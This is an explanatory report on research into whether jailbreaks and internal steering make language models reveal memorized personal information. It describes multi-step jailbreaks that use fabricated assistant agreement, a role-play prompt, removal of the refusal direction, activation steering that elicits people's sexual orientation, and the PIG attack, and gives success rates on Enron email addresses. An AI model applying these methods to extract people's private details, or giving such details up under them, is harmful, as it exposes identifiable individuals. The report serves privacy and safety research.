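# Jailbreaking safety filters to make language models reveal memorized personal information

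## How does personal information get into a model, and what keeps it from coming out?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. This text includes personal information, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a phone number, a home address or a health condition. Models store part of it, so companies train their chatbots to decline requests for private details and add further checks around the model. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. Security researchers combine jailbreaks with methods for recovering training data to find out how much personal information the models store but refuse to reveal.

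Training data contains a lot of personal information. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that the Pile, an open training collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 280,000 North American phone numbers written without a country code. They searched the collection and hand-checked a sample of the hits to correct for false alarms. The Pile is small by current standards; Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about forty times as many tokens.

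### Why training stores some passages word for word

During pre-training, the first stage of building a model, the model is given part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for each token in the training text. The result is a base model, which continues text but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant.

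General patterns are enough to predict most text. Suppose a piano tuner named Ilse Tarrowby has her phone number at the bottom of an old recital programme on the web. Grammar and a little knowledge of concerts predict most of the programme, but not the last seven digits of her number. Training can make those digits more probable only by adjusting the weights to tie them to this particular text, and if it does that strongly enough, the number is in the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that base models unsurprisingly sometimes emit training text, since they are trained to produce such text.

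Most passages leave no such trace. Repetition makes one more likely, which *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely corroborated result in the literature. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorization rises more than proportionally with repetition, so models seldom memorize text that appears only a few times. If only one web page lists Tarrowby's number, she is probably safer than a colleague whose number appears on fifty directory sites.

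The cleanest evidence comes from researchers who planted the data themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained inserted passages, including made-up biographies with birthdays and email addresses. They inserted some passages once and others up to 256 times. Models memorized passages more when they saw more copies, and a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) needed fewer copies than one with 1 billion. The same number of copies led to less memorization in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Memorization of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had weakened by the end, while passages that appeared only in the last quarter were memorized better than those spread over the whole run.

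*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the memorization rate rises roughly with the logarithm of model size. However, the rate also varies a good deal between model families, and a more capable model does not necessarily have a higher one. A chatbot's capability ranking is therefore a poor guide to how much of Tarrowby's recital programme it has memorized.

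### What counts as memorized

Nasr and colleagues consider a training example memorized if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. To count cases, they require a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. An extraction attack queries a model to try to recover data from its training set. A failed attack is weak evidence that the data wasn't memorized, because a better prompt may exist.

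Researchers who already have the training text usually run a simpler test. As *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes it, they take a 100-token passage, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

The length requirement reduces the chance of mistaking a lucky guess for memorization. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, it produces a 50-token passage about once in 200 tries (0.9 to the power 50 is roughly 0.005) and a 10-token passage about once in three. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on an open model, OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from after its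 training cutoff. With 10-token endings, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. It cannot have memorized the later passages, so 1.84% is the false-positive rate, about a quarter of the apparent success. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one false positive turned out to be text that was in the training data.

The same authors distinguish memorization from extraction more sharply than Nasr and colleagues do. They call a passage memorized if the model gives it a probability too high for general predictability to explain, and extractably memorized only if it would also come out within a realistic number of attempts. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

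None of this fits a phone number very well. Tarrowby's is only a handful of tokens long, so a model could memorize it perfectly and a 50-token test would never detect it. An attacker is also unlikely to have the recital programme, and will more likely start from her name. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) defines this ability separately, saying that a model associates x with y if it produces y from a prompt that contains x but not y. Models can be much worse at this than at continuing text from their training data. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) reports that its best model completed up to 8.8% of email addresses when given the text that preceded them in training, but very few when given only the person's name.

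Newer measurements show the same pattern. Subramani and colleagues gave models from the open Pythia family up to 80 tokens of the original text preceding each of 483 real details. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. The largest got almost 20% of the email addresses right but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, asked for details by association in 32 languages. Prompts built on name and phone number pairs recovered no numbers from any of their three models, and prompts that also used the person's email address recovered a handful. Recovery was somewhat better for email addresses, though many of the correct answers look like guesses from common patterns such as firstname.lastname. The models in both studies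 are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates should not be applied to current chatbots. The ordering seems more likely to hold: continuing a known text is easier than going from a name to a number, and an email address is easier to get right than a phone number, partly because it is easier to guess.

### Three places a detail can come from

If a chatbot does give Tarrowby's correct number, the number may have come from the weights, as described so far. It may also have been in the conversation already, because the user pasted in a contact list or the business running the chatbot put a staff directory in its standing instructions. Or the system may have fetched it from the web or a company database while answering, which is called retrieval. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likewise lists training data, retrieval databases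 and the application designer's instructions as separate targets for extracting information.

A number is memorized training data only if it comes from the model's weights, so a correct number from a chatbot with web search switched on is no evidence of memorization. Taking down the recital programme stops a search tool from finding it but doesn't change the weights of any model already trained on it.

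### What stands between the request and the answer

A safety filter is any safeguard between a request and a harmful answer, whether trained into the model or run as a separate program. A deployed chatbot normally has several.

The first safeguard is alignment training, which developers do before release. After pre-training, they teach the model to follow instructions in a conversational format, then optimize it to give answers that people rate highly under a set of guidelines, which includes refusing certain requests. Some of the guidelines on personal information are public. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant not to give out private or sensitive details about people, even if anyone could find them on the web. The rule depends on context, so the assistant should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. The document describes how OpenAI wants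 its models to behave, which is weaker evidence than a test of what they do. Alignment training works by rewarding different outputs, which leaves open whether it also removes information stored during pre-training.

The chat format makes extraction harder, almost by accident. A base model given the line that precedes Tarrowby's number in the programme will continue the text, possibly with the number. A chat product wraps that line in a template that marks the developer's instructions, the user's message and the start of the assistant's turn. The model continues from the last marker, so it writes a reply. Users of an ordinary chat product cannot remove these markers. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for this reason, older extraction attacks, which gave a model scraps of web text to continue, no longer apply directly, whether or not the model would refuse.

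The template contains the system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the application's designer places before the conversation. Designers can use it to instruct the model not to reveal contact details. According to NIST, the system prompt is vulnerable because the user's text joins the same stream of input and may contain instructions that override it.

The last safeguard is checking inputs and outputs with separate programs that block suspicious requests or hold back suspicious replies. For phone numbers and email addresses, the obvious check is to search for strings in the right format, but such searches make many mistakes. Subramani and colleagues wrote improved detection rules for cleaning training data, yet only about three in ten of the strings those rules flagged as phone numbers were phone numbers. Searching by format also cannot distinguish a private person's number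 from a business's.

### What a jailbreak changes

NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, and groups hand-written jailbreaks by why they work. Some create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by assigning it a role in which refusing would be out of character. Others put the request in a form that the model can read but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

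An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as any chatbot customer can. With white-box access, they can also inspect or change the model's internals, as anyone can when the weights are public. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't face the vendor's system prompt or output checks. Fine-tuning services fall in between, because customers can train a company's model further on a small dataset of their own but can't see the weights.

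*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models*, a survey by Das, Amini and Wu (2024), illustrates the privacy threat with a scenario in which a malicious user sends a jailbreak to a chatbot and receives email addresses and contact numbers. The scenario is a fair warning, but it assumes that the details are available to extract. A chatbot can disclose Tarrowby's real number from memory only if three conditions hold.

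- Her number is stored in the weights.
- The prompt leads the model to it.
- The model states it instead of refusing, and no outside check holds the reply back.

Wei and colleagues found that their models memorized some kinds of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others, so a model may have memorized one fact from a biography but not another.

In the same experiment, the attacks' accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included most of a biography, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens were nearly 100% accurate for biographies that had appeared 16 times. When it included only the name, accuracy on the same model dropped sharply. Name-only attacks did better on a model trained on rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies, at least when there were many rewordings. A person described in different words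 on many pages may therefore be easier to look up by name than one whose single page has been copied widely without changes.

A jailbreak acts mainly on the model's refusal. It cannot put Tarrowby's number into the weights, and a prompt that bypasses the refusal adds no information about her that would help the model retrieve the number. Some attacks are partial exceptions. An attack that takes the model out of the chat format entirely may make it continue text as the base model did, which changes what the prompt can retrieve as well as what the model will output.

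This is why experiments need two scores. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answer is true. Recall accuracy is the share of requests for which it gives the correct detail. A jailbroken chatbot that has never stored Tarrowby's number can still reply with a correctly formatted ten-digit number and a plausible area code. That reply raises the compliance rate but not recall accuracy, because the number is unassigned or belongs to someone else.

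## Does safety training erase memorized information or only hide it?

A jailbreak can bring out Tarrowby's number only if the number is still in the weights after alignment training. That training may have erased it, so that nothing in the model connects her name to those digits. Or it may have only hidden the number, so that the connection remains but the model has learned to write replies that don't use it. Someone chatting with the model sees the same refusal in both cases. Most of the evidence favours hiding, though much of it comes from web text, books and famous people, and it doesn't rule out that some information is lost.

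Researchers can test whether safety training erased a memorized phone number or only hid it by changing the model's behaviour without supplying the number. They can reword the request, alter the model's internals or train it further on unrelated text. If the number was erased, these methods should produce the correct digits no more often than for a number that was never in the training data. If it was hidden, at least one of them should work. A correct phone number is very hard to guess, so recovering one shows that the model still stored it, but a failed attack proves little. Researchers also need to know that the model had memorized the number before safety training, because they could otherwise mistake a number it never stored for one that training erased.

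### The same prompts on two OpenAI models

Nasr and colleagues compared models using random scraps of web text. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, an aligned model behind ChatGPT at the time, five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced 50 million tokens. They then searched for its output in nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. Only 0.02% of the tokens lay in copied 50-token sequences. Nine open models without alignment training had scored between 0.09% and 1.4% on the same kind of prompt. The most telling comparison was with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. At least 0.85% of its tokens were copied, about forty times the aligned model's rate. (The figure is a minimum because the search collection didn't include all of OpenAI's training data.)

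Either gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized far less text than the other models, or alignment training kept it from reproducing the large amount it had memorized. Nasr and colleagues thought the first explanation unlikely. Larger models tend to memorize more, so such a low rate would suggest a very small model, and gpt-3.5-turbo performed too well for that. Its sibling model reproduced memorized text at a much higher rate, which also suggests that alignment training hid the text, provided the two models are otherwise alike.

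But that is an assumption, because OpenAI had not published the size of either model, and the two could also differ in their training text or in how many times they went through it. Any of these differences could produce a gap without anything being hidden. The rates are also rather unstable. In a separate run of 1,000 completions per model, they were 0.08% and 2.48%. The gap was still about thirtyfold, so it is probably real, but its cause is still unclear. Nasr and colleagues' later attacks settle the matter for gpt-3.5-turbo, because they drew copied text out of it at higher rates than they had seen from the sibling model.

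The model also refused very little in the experiment, since a prompt of five Wikipedia tokens contains no request for private information. The chat format probably accounts for much of the gap, and a jailbreak that only gets the model to agree to a request may not overcome the obstacle created by the format.

### Before and after alignment training

Meta's Llama 2 allows a fairer comparison, because Meta published both the base models and the chat versions it made from them. When Nasr and colleagues prompted the base models with the same Wikipedia snippets, copied text made up 0.7% of the output of the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.4% for the 13-billion one and 4.11% for the 70-billion one. The figure was 0.0% for all three chat versions. Differences in size or pre-training data cannot explain this drop.

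Safety training may have erased some memorized text, however. When Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models to continue text again, the models produced memorized text at only a third to two-thirds of the base models' rates. The researchers think stronger attacks might recover more. They may be right, but this experiment cannot determine whether the remaining text was hidden or erased.

Standard attacks also recover very little from newer aligned models. In *Retracing the Past* (2025), one existing attack recovered no exact passages from any of the aligned models tested, and another usually recovered fewer than 1%. The paper's own attack, combined with fine-tuning, recovered 2.8% to 6.0%. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it succeeded 17% to 19% of the time if the researchers allowed five or ten wrong tokens in a 50-token passage. Exact matching therefore misses much of the text that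 the model can reproduce almost correctly. An almost correct passage from a novel is still a serious leak, but Tarrowby's phone number is useless to a caller if even one digit is wrong.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compares the base and aligned versions of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same books, and concludes that alignment "hides memorization rather than removing it". The base model's high extractability doesn't show this by itself, for the same reason as with Llama 2. The better evidence is that fine-tuning aligned models on one author's books made them reproduce passages by unrelated authors. Those passages weren't in the fine-tuning books, so the models must have memorized them earlier. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) likewise says that an extraction attack that uses fine-tuning should get credit only for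 text from earlier training, and considers it well established that fine-tuning can surface such text.

### Why a refusal can leave the fact in place

Suppose an alignment training example asks for a private person's phone number, and the raters prefer "I can't share that" to a string of digits. Training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable. It can do this just by making the model more likely to begin with "I can't", because once a reply starts that way, the digits don't follow. No step finds where the weights store the number and removes it.

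Tarrowby almost certainly appears in no alignment example, yet the chatbot declines to give her number, so it must have learned something general about requests for phone numbers. This also suggests that safety training hides the numbers rather than erasing them. Erasing them would mean changing what the model stores about each of the many people in its training data, and there is no reason to expect a modest set of examples about other people to do that.

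This argument makes deliberate erasure implausible, but safety training might still erase some details by accident. A model uses the same weights for many things, so training it on one task can damage what it stored for another. Wei and colleagues found that a model's memory of planted passages faded when the passages appeared only early in pre-training. Alignment training comes after pre-training, so a number that the model had barely memorized might well not survive it.

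Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked inside models for such changes. They gave a model a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and a false one that differed only in the city. Then they copied the model's internal state at one point in the network from its run on the true statement into its run on the false one. If the answer moved from "false" towards "true", that point helped carry the fact. Repeating this across the network mapped where the model processes such facts.

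The maps for the base and aligned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. The researchers also copied internal states from one version into the other. States from the base model nearly always worked in the aligned model, but the reverse often failed. So the aligned model could still use the base model's representations of facts, and had also developed some new ones.

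This is good evidence that alignment training leaves general knowledge in place, but weaker evidence that it does the same for phone numbers. The statements covered topics such as cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish vocabulary, which appear repeatedly in training text, and the model only had to judge them true or false. A model could keep all of that knowledge and still lose a seven-digit phone number that appeared on only a handful of pages.

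Du and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues of a model trained not to produce toxic language. The parts of the network that promoted such language remained, and the model learned to bypass them. Toxic language isn't personal information either, but the study is a direct example of alignment training suppressing an output without removing its source.

### How models represent refusal

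If refusing is separate from storing facts, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Much of the work on this uses activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers average these lists separately for prompts the model should refuse and for harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is called a refusal direction. Strengthening it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer many requests it would otherwise refuse.

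Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction, unlike the maps of factual knowledge, changed a lot between the base and aligned models. The aligned Llama 3.1 refused 98% of harmful prompts. It refused only 1% after the researchers removed its own refusal direction, but still refused 95% after they removed the direction found in the base model. Alignment training apparently changed how the model refuses far more than where it handles facts.

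Removing a refusal direction does not always eliminate refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) removed one from an aligned Llama 3.1 of the same size, using a different set of prompts, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. Both experiments measured only compliance, not whether the answers were correct.

A single direction also doesn't fully explain refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. The directions were only moderately similar, yet strengthening almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. Removing the safety direction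 mostly stopped refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have more specific features. They tested three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

A model may also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *HARC* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in two models and found that the directions diverged in certain layers, most clearly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a jailbroken model may still internally represent a request for Tarrowby's address as harmful while answering it.

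For personal information, the most relevant comparison is between "I won't tell you" and "I don't know". In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts on topics that included access to personal data. Each set had one prompt about something made up or unknowable, one about something real but sensitive, and two similar harmless prompts as controls. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were closely aligned, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated). The features that distinguished "don't know" from "won't" emerged mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal before specifying the grounds.

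If they're right, an attack that weakens the shared signal could weaken both kinds of refusal. A chatbot might then reveal Tarrowby's number if it had stored it, or make one up instead of admitting that it hadn't. Their steering experiments strengthened the signal, so the effect of weakening it is still an inference. But the possibility is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot that stops refusing is recalling memorized information.

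### An attack on a private attribute

Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to personally identifiable information (PII) in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*. They used a language model to list public figures whose sexual orientation is publicly known, and 863 names remained after two people checked the list. They then asked seven open models a plain question about each person's orientation. Another language model classified each reply as a disclosure of an orientation, a refusal, a statement that the information was unavailable, or an ambiguous answer.

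Without any attack, the share of people for whom a model disclosed an orientation ranged from 1.5% to 84%, depending on the model. Even two generations of Meta's Llama models behaved quite differently. The researchers suggest that the privacy policies companies applied during alignment training explain part of this variation, though the training data may also differ. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored little about these people.

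Next, they tested whether activations predict a refusal before the model writes anything. They trained a simple classifier on each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The best one on Llama 2 7B had an AUC of 0.89, meaning that, given one person the model had refused to discuss and one it had answered about, the classifier would identify which was which 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

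That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best score among 1,024 classifiers tested on only about 55 people. Even if all 1,024 had been guessing at random, the best would still have scored roughly 0.75. It is also unclear what the classifier detected. The questions differed only in the name, so it had learned to distinguish between names. It may have detected an upcoming refusal, or partly how widely the press had reported on the named person's private life.

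The researchers then shifted the activations of the most predictive heads towards the pattern that went with disclosure. They did this in three models, for people whose orientation the model had not disclosed before.

| Model | People not disclosed before | Disclosed in at least one setting | Judged factual in at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 (82%) | 505 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 301 | 289 (96%) | 260 |
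| GLM-4 9B | 264 | 212 (80%) | 146 |

The disclosure column shows that the intervention gets models to answer, but the rates of 80% to 96% overstate its reliability. The researchers tried 66 combinations of settings and counted a person if any combination produced a disclosure, and only a limited range of settings worked well. The starting group also included people for whom the model had answered that it had no information, so some disclosures may be guesses that replaced a correct answer.

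The last column is harder to trust. A person counts if a language model judged at least one of up to 66 answers to be factual, and this attribute has only a few common values. If the altered model answered "gay" in one setting and "straight" in another, one answer would very likely be right regardless of what the model had stored, and an attacker would not know which. The judge also had no web access, so it relied on its own memory.

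Because of this weakness, Nakka and colleagues checked answers by hand until they had confirmed disclosures about ten people per model. This shows that correct disclosures happen, but because they stopped at ten, it doesn't give an accuracy rate. The most convincing cases are those where the model also named the person's partner, since a name is much harder to guess than a sexual orientation. In these cases, the models had very probably retained personal information that they refused to give when asked directly.

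It is unclear how far this applies to someone like Tarrowby, because a celebrity's marriage appears on thousands of pages and her phone number on one. The attack also needs white-box access, so it doesn't directly show what a customer could get from a commercial chatbot.

### Memorized email addresses that become easier to extract

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) provides a better control. The study used email addresses from the Enron collection, a public set of emails from a failed US energy company. Models had memorized these addresses long before the experiment. The researchers further trained three instruction-tuned models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers to harmless factual questions that contained no personal information. Afterwards, the models revealed more of the memorized addresses, whether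 or not the researchers asked about particular people.

The researchers also tested decoy addresses that the models had never seen, and recovered none at any stage. If the extra training had simply made the models more willing to guess, good guesses should have produced some decoys too. The extra training data didn't contain the real addresses, so the models couldn't have learned them from it. They must have already stored the addresses in a form that the original attacks couldn't reach.

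Refusals hardly changed during this training, so they can't have been the only thing preventing the model from revealing the addresses. A developer who checked only whether the model still declined requests for private information would have missed the change. Some memorized details seem hard to retrieve for reasons unrelated to the model's willingness to answer, and an attacker who gets past the refusal still has to overcome those obstacles. The study covers only English-language Enron addresses and counts only exact matches, and results may differ for phone numbers.

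## What happens when a jailbroken chatbot is asked for someone's contact details?

Most tests of this question use staff emails from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the emails while investigating the company. The collection holds about half a million messages from about 150 users, mostly senior managers, according to the Library of Congress record *Enron email dataset* (2015).

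To test whether a chatbot recalls someone's address, researchers need a real address that they can check and that the model has probably seen. Companies seldom publish their training data, so it is hard to know what a commercial chatbot has seen. The Enron emails are a reasonable choice because several popular websites host them and the Pile includes them. They also contain a lot of repetition. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages in the raw collection and kept only 200,399 after removing computer-generated folders, many of them full of duplicates. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so a busy Enron manager's address is probably much easier to extract than Tarrowby's phone number.

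The Enron email collection has drawbacks as a test. The people who prepared it replaced invalid addresses with ones in the form user@enron.com wherever they could make out the recipient's name, so a model could guess some of the "correct" addresses from that pattern. Nakka and colleagues, who studied public figures instead, add that developers often remove email addresses from training text. They also argue that tests using the Enron emails are a poor guide to real-world leakage because most models have trained on those emails.

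### Three ways of asking ChatGPT

In March 2023, Li, Guo and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo for the contact details of several hundred people (*Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, 2023). They gave the model each person's name and a pointer to their organisation, but none of the text that surrounds the contact details online. The model therefore had to link a name to contact details, which is harder than continuing a passage it has seen.

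The researchers asked in three ways. The direct request was an ordinary question. For the role-play request, they first sent a jailbreak prompt that was circulating on Reddit at the time, with instructions for the model to act as an unrestricted version of itself. They asked their question after the model replied. For the multi-step request, they wrote the model's reply themselves and had it agree to the jailbreak. They also invited the model to guess if it didn't know the answer or had ethical objections.

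The multi-step version works because API users can write the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own. Once the assistant appears to have agreed, the model is less likely to refuse. Inviting the model to guess removes another obstacle, because it no longer has to present its answer as someone's real address, but guessing also makes wrong answers more likely.

For each group, the table shows how many replies contained an address or phone number in the right format and how many of those were correct. The frequent addresses end in enron.com and appear often in the emails, while the infrequent ones belong to other domains. The academics' details come from the web pages of computer science departments. For the last row, the researchers sent the multi-step request five times per person and took the most common answer.

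| Request | Frequent Enron addresses (88) | Infrequent Enron addresses (100) | Academics' addresses (50) | Enron phone numbers (300) | Academics' phone numbers (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Role-play | 46 / 26 | 50 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 77 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Multi-step | 85 / 37 | 97 / 0 | 48 / 2 | 101 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Multi-step with voting | 83 / 52 | 98 / 0 | 44 / 2 | 101 / 0 | 20 / 0 |

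Each stronger attack produced more correct answers for the frequent addresses, and the strongest got 52 of 88 (59%) right. Even the direct request revealed the correct address at least once for 7 of the 88 when Li and colleagues sent it five times per person.

The multi-step request got the model to offer an address for 97% of the people in both the frequent and infrequent groups, but recall accuracy was 42% for the frequent addresses and zero for the infrequent ones. A researcher who measured only compliance would have seen no difference between the groups.

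The academics' addresses are perhaps the clearest case of a jailbreak producing more answers without producing more correct ones. The role-play jailbreak produced ten addresses and the multi-step jailbreak produced 48, but each produced only two correct ones. The multi-step jailbreak's compliance rate was almost five times as high, yet it would only have given an attacker 38 more wrong addresses to sort through.

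Even for the frequent Enron addresses, the extra answers were less accurate. Of the addresses the model offered, 57% were correct after the role-play jailbreak, compared with 44% after the multi-step one. One would expect this drop if the model gives its highest-confidence answers first and adds less certain ones when invited to guess, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. They warn that the model may have guessed some of the correct addresses from common patterns.

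### Phone numbers

The model did not reveal any of the 350 phone numbers in full, partly because it often still refused. The multi-step jailbreak got it to offer a phone number for only a third of the Enron names, compared with 97% when it was asked for the frequent email addresses. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may treat phone numbers as more sensitive. The 121 phone numbers it did offer across the two groups were all wrong.

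A sample of that size can't rule out occasional success. If 2% of the numbers the model offered were correct, a sample of 121 would still contain no correct ones about 9% of the time. The result does rule out a success rate close to the one for frequent email addresses.

The researchers also counted near misses, meaning answers that shared at least six consecutive digits with the true number. For the Enron names, the role-play jailbreak produced 12 of these and the multi-step one only 8, although the multi-step one got the model to offer more numbers. For the academics, the count rose from 2 with the role-play jailbreak to 7 with the multi-step one. The matching digits were usually the area code and the next three digits, which colleagues in the same office often share. A model could infer these six digits from where someone works, which would still leave 10,000 possibilities for the last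 four.

Someone like Tarrowby, whose number appears on one old page, has more in common with the people in these phone columns than with Enron's managers.

### Whole emails

Phone numbers and addresses are so short that it is hard to tell from them whether the model had memorized any Enron text. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the contents of 50 emails from one sender. They gave the model each email's sender, recipient, date, subject and message identifier, and asked for the text.

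On average, the replies contained about 12% of the words in the real emails, and the jailbreaks made almost no difference (11.6% for the direct request and 12.4% for the multi-step one). Overlap that low could be mostly common words. But a few replies were much closer, and one reproduced a message of several paragraphs almost word for word. A match that long is unlikely to be chance, so the model had very probably memorized that email.

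In a shorter example, the model reproduced most of a message but left out the sentence that gave a colleague's phone number. This one example can't show whether the model withheld the number or had not memorized it.

Li and colleagues also tested Microsoft's New Bing, but its correct answers may have come from searching the web.

### More answers, fewer correct ones

The two scores can also rank models differently. Li and colleagues tried the multi-step jailbreak on three open models with 7 billion parameters, using the same 88 frequent Enron addresses. Vicuna offered 59 addresses, of which 3 were correct, while Llama 2 offered 28, of which 8 were correct. Vicuna would therefore seem leakier if ranked by compliance, although Llama 2 revealed more real addresses.

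Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *PIG*. They again asked for Enron email addresses, using plain requests, six existing jailbreaks and a new one of their own on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested most attacks on each model with 200 requests without examples and another 200 that first listed five other people with their addresses.

The paper's new attack, PIG, needs white-box access. It puts text before the question and uses the model's internals to revise that text step by step, making the reply more likely to open agreeably. It stops as soon as the reply contains something that looks like the right kind of detail. The search can't reward a correct answer because the attacker doesn't know the true address. PIG is therefore a method for raising compliance, and any gain in recall accuracy is a side effect.

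Without examples, PIG eliminated refusals on all four models, as designed, and every reply contained something resembling an email address, but none contained the right one. Of the other methods, only one jailbreak recovered any correct addresses, reaching 0.5% on Vicuna. Li and colleagues had recovered a few addresses from the same Llama 2 model without examples, probably because they had picked addresses that appear often and end in enron.com.

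Five examples changed the results considerably. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the share of requests the model refused, and the second is the share of replies that contained the correct address.

| Attack, with five examples | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 77% / 12.5% | 58% / 9.5% | 9% / 47% | 9% / 29.5% |
| Request hidden in code | 0% / 0% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2.5% |
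| Request inside a layered story | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 6% |
| Collection of 29 techniques | 0% / 49% | 2% / 51.5% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 38.5% |
| PIG | 0% / 62.5% | 0.5% / 47% | 0% / 57% | 0% / 41% |

Adding the examples alone raised the figures for plain requests from zero to between 9.5% and 47%. The examples may have helped the model retrieve emails from its training data, since at least one of the request templates imitates the header of a forwarded message. They may also have made guessing easier. PIG then raised the figures to between 41% and 62.5%, though an older collection of 29 techniques beat it on Mistral and Vicuna.

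PIG added most where the model had been refusing most. Its gain over the plain request was 50 percentage points on Llama 2 and 37.5 on Mistral, but only 10 to 12 on Vicuna and Llama 3, which had refused just 9% of plain requests. This suggests that the jailbreak mainly released answers that refusals had been blocking. When Llama 2 didn't refuse a plain request, it was right roughly 54% of the time, not far below its 62.5% under PIG. Mistral fits less well, with 23% against 47%, so PIG may have improved its answers too, or Mistral may have refused the easier requests. (These shares are approximate, because a reply can contain both a refusal and the address.)

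Two of the jailbreaks, which hid the request in code or in a layered story, eliminated refusals on every model but recovered fewer addresses than simply asking. On Vicuna, plain requests with examples were correct 47% of the time, compared with 0% for both jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues attribute the story method's weak results to the complexity of its invented scenarios. Small models may well fail to pick out the question in such scenarios.

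Disguising the request may also remove cues that help the model recall the address. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models without jailbreaks. The researchers gave the models the text that precedes an email address, phone number or Twitter handle on a web page, and checked whether they completed it correctly. The models still recovered some of the details from faithful translations into four other languages. Recovery dropped sharply when the researchers paraphrased the text, even in the original English. A jailbreak that rewrites a request could weaken recall in the same way, although the study's prompts contained far more of the original text than a request that gives only a name.

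### What counts as a match

Wang and colleagues report a third score, "approximate match", which reaches 100% for PIG on every model. Despite its name, the score only checks whether the reply contains an ending such as .com, .net or .edu, so an invented address or another person's address also passes.

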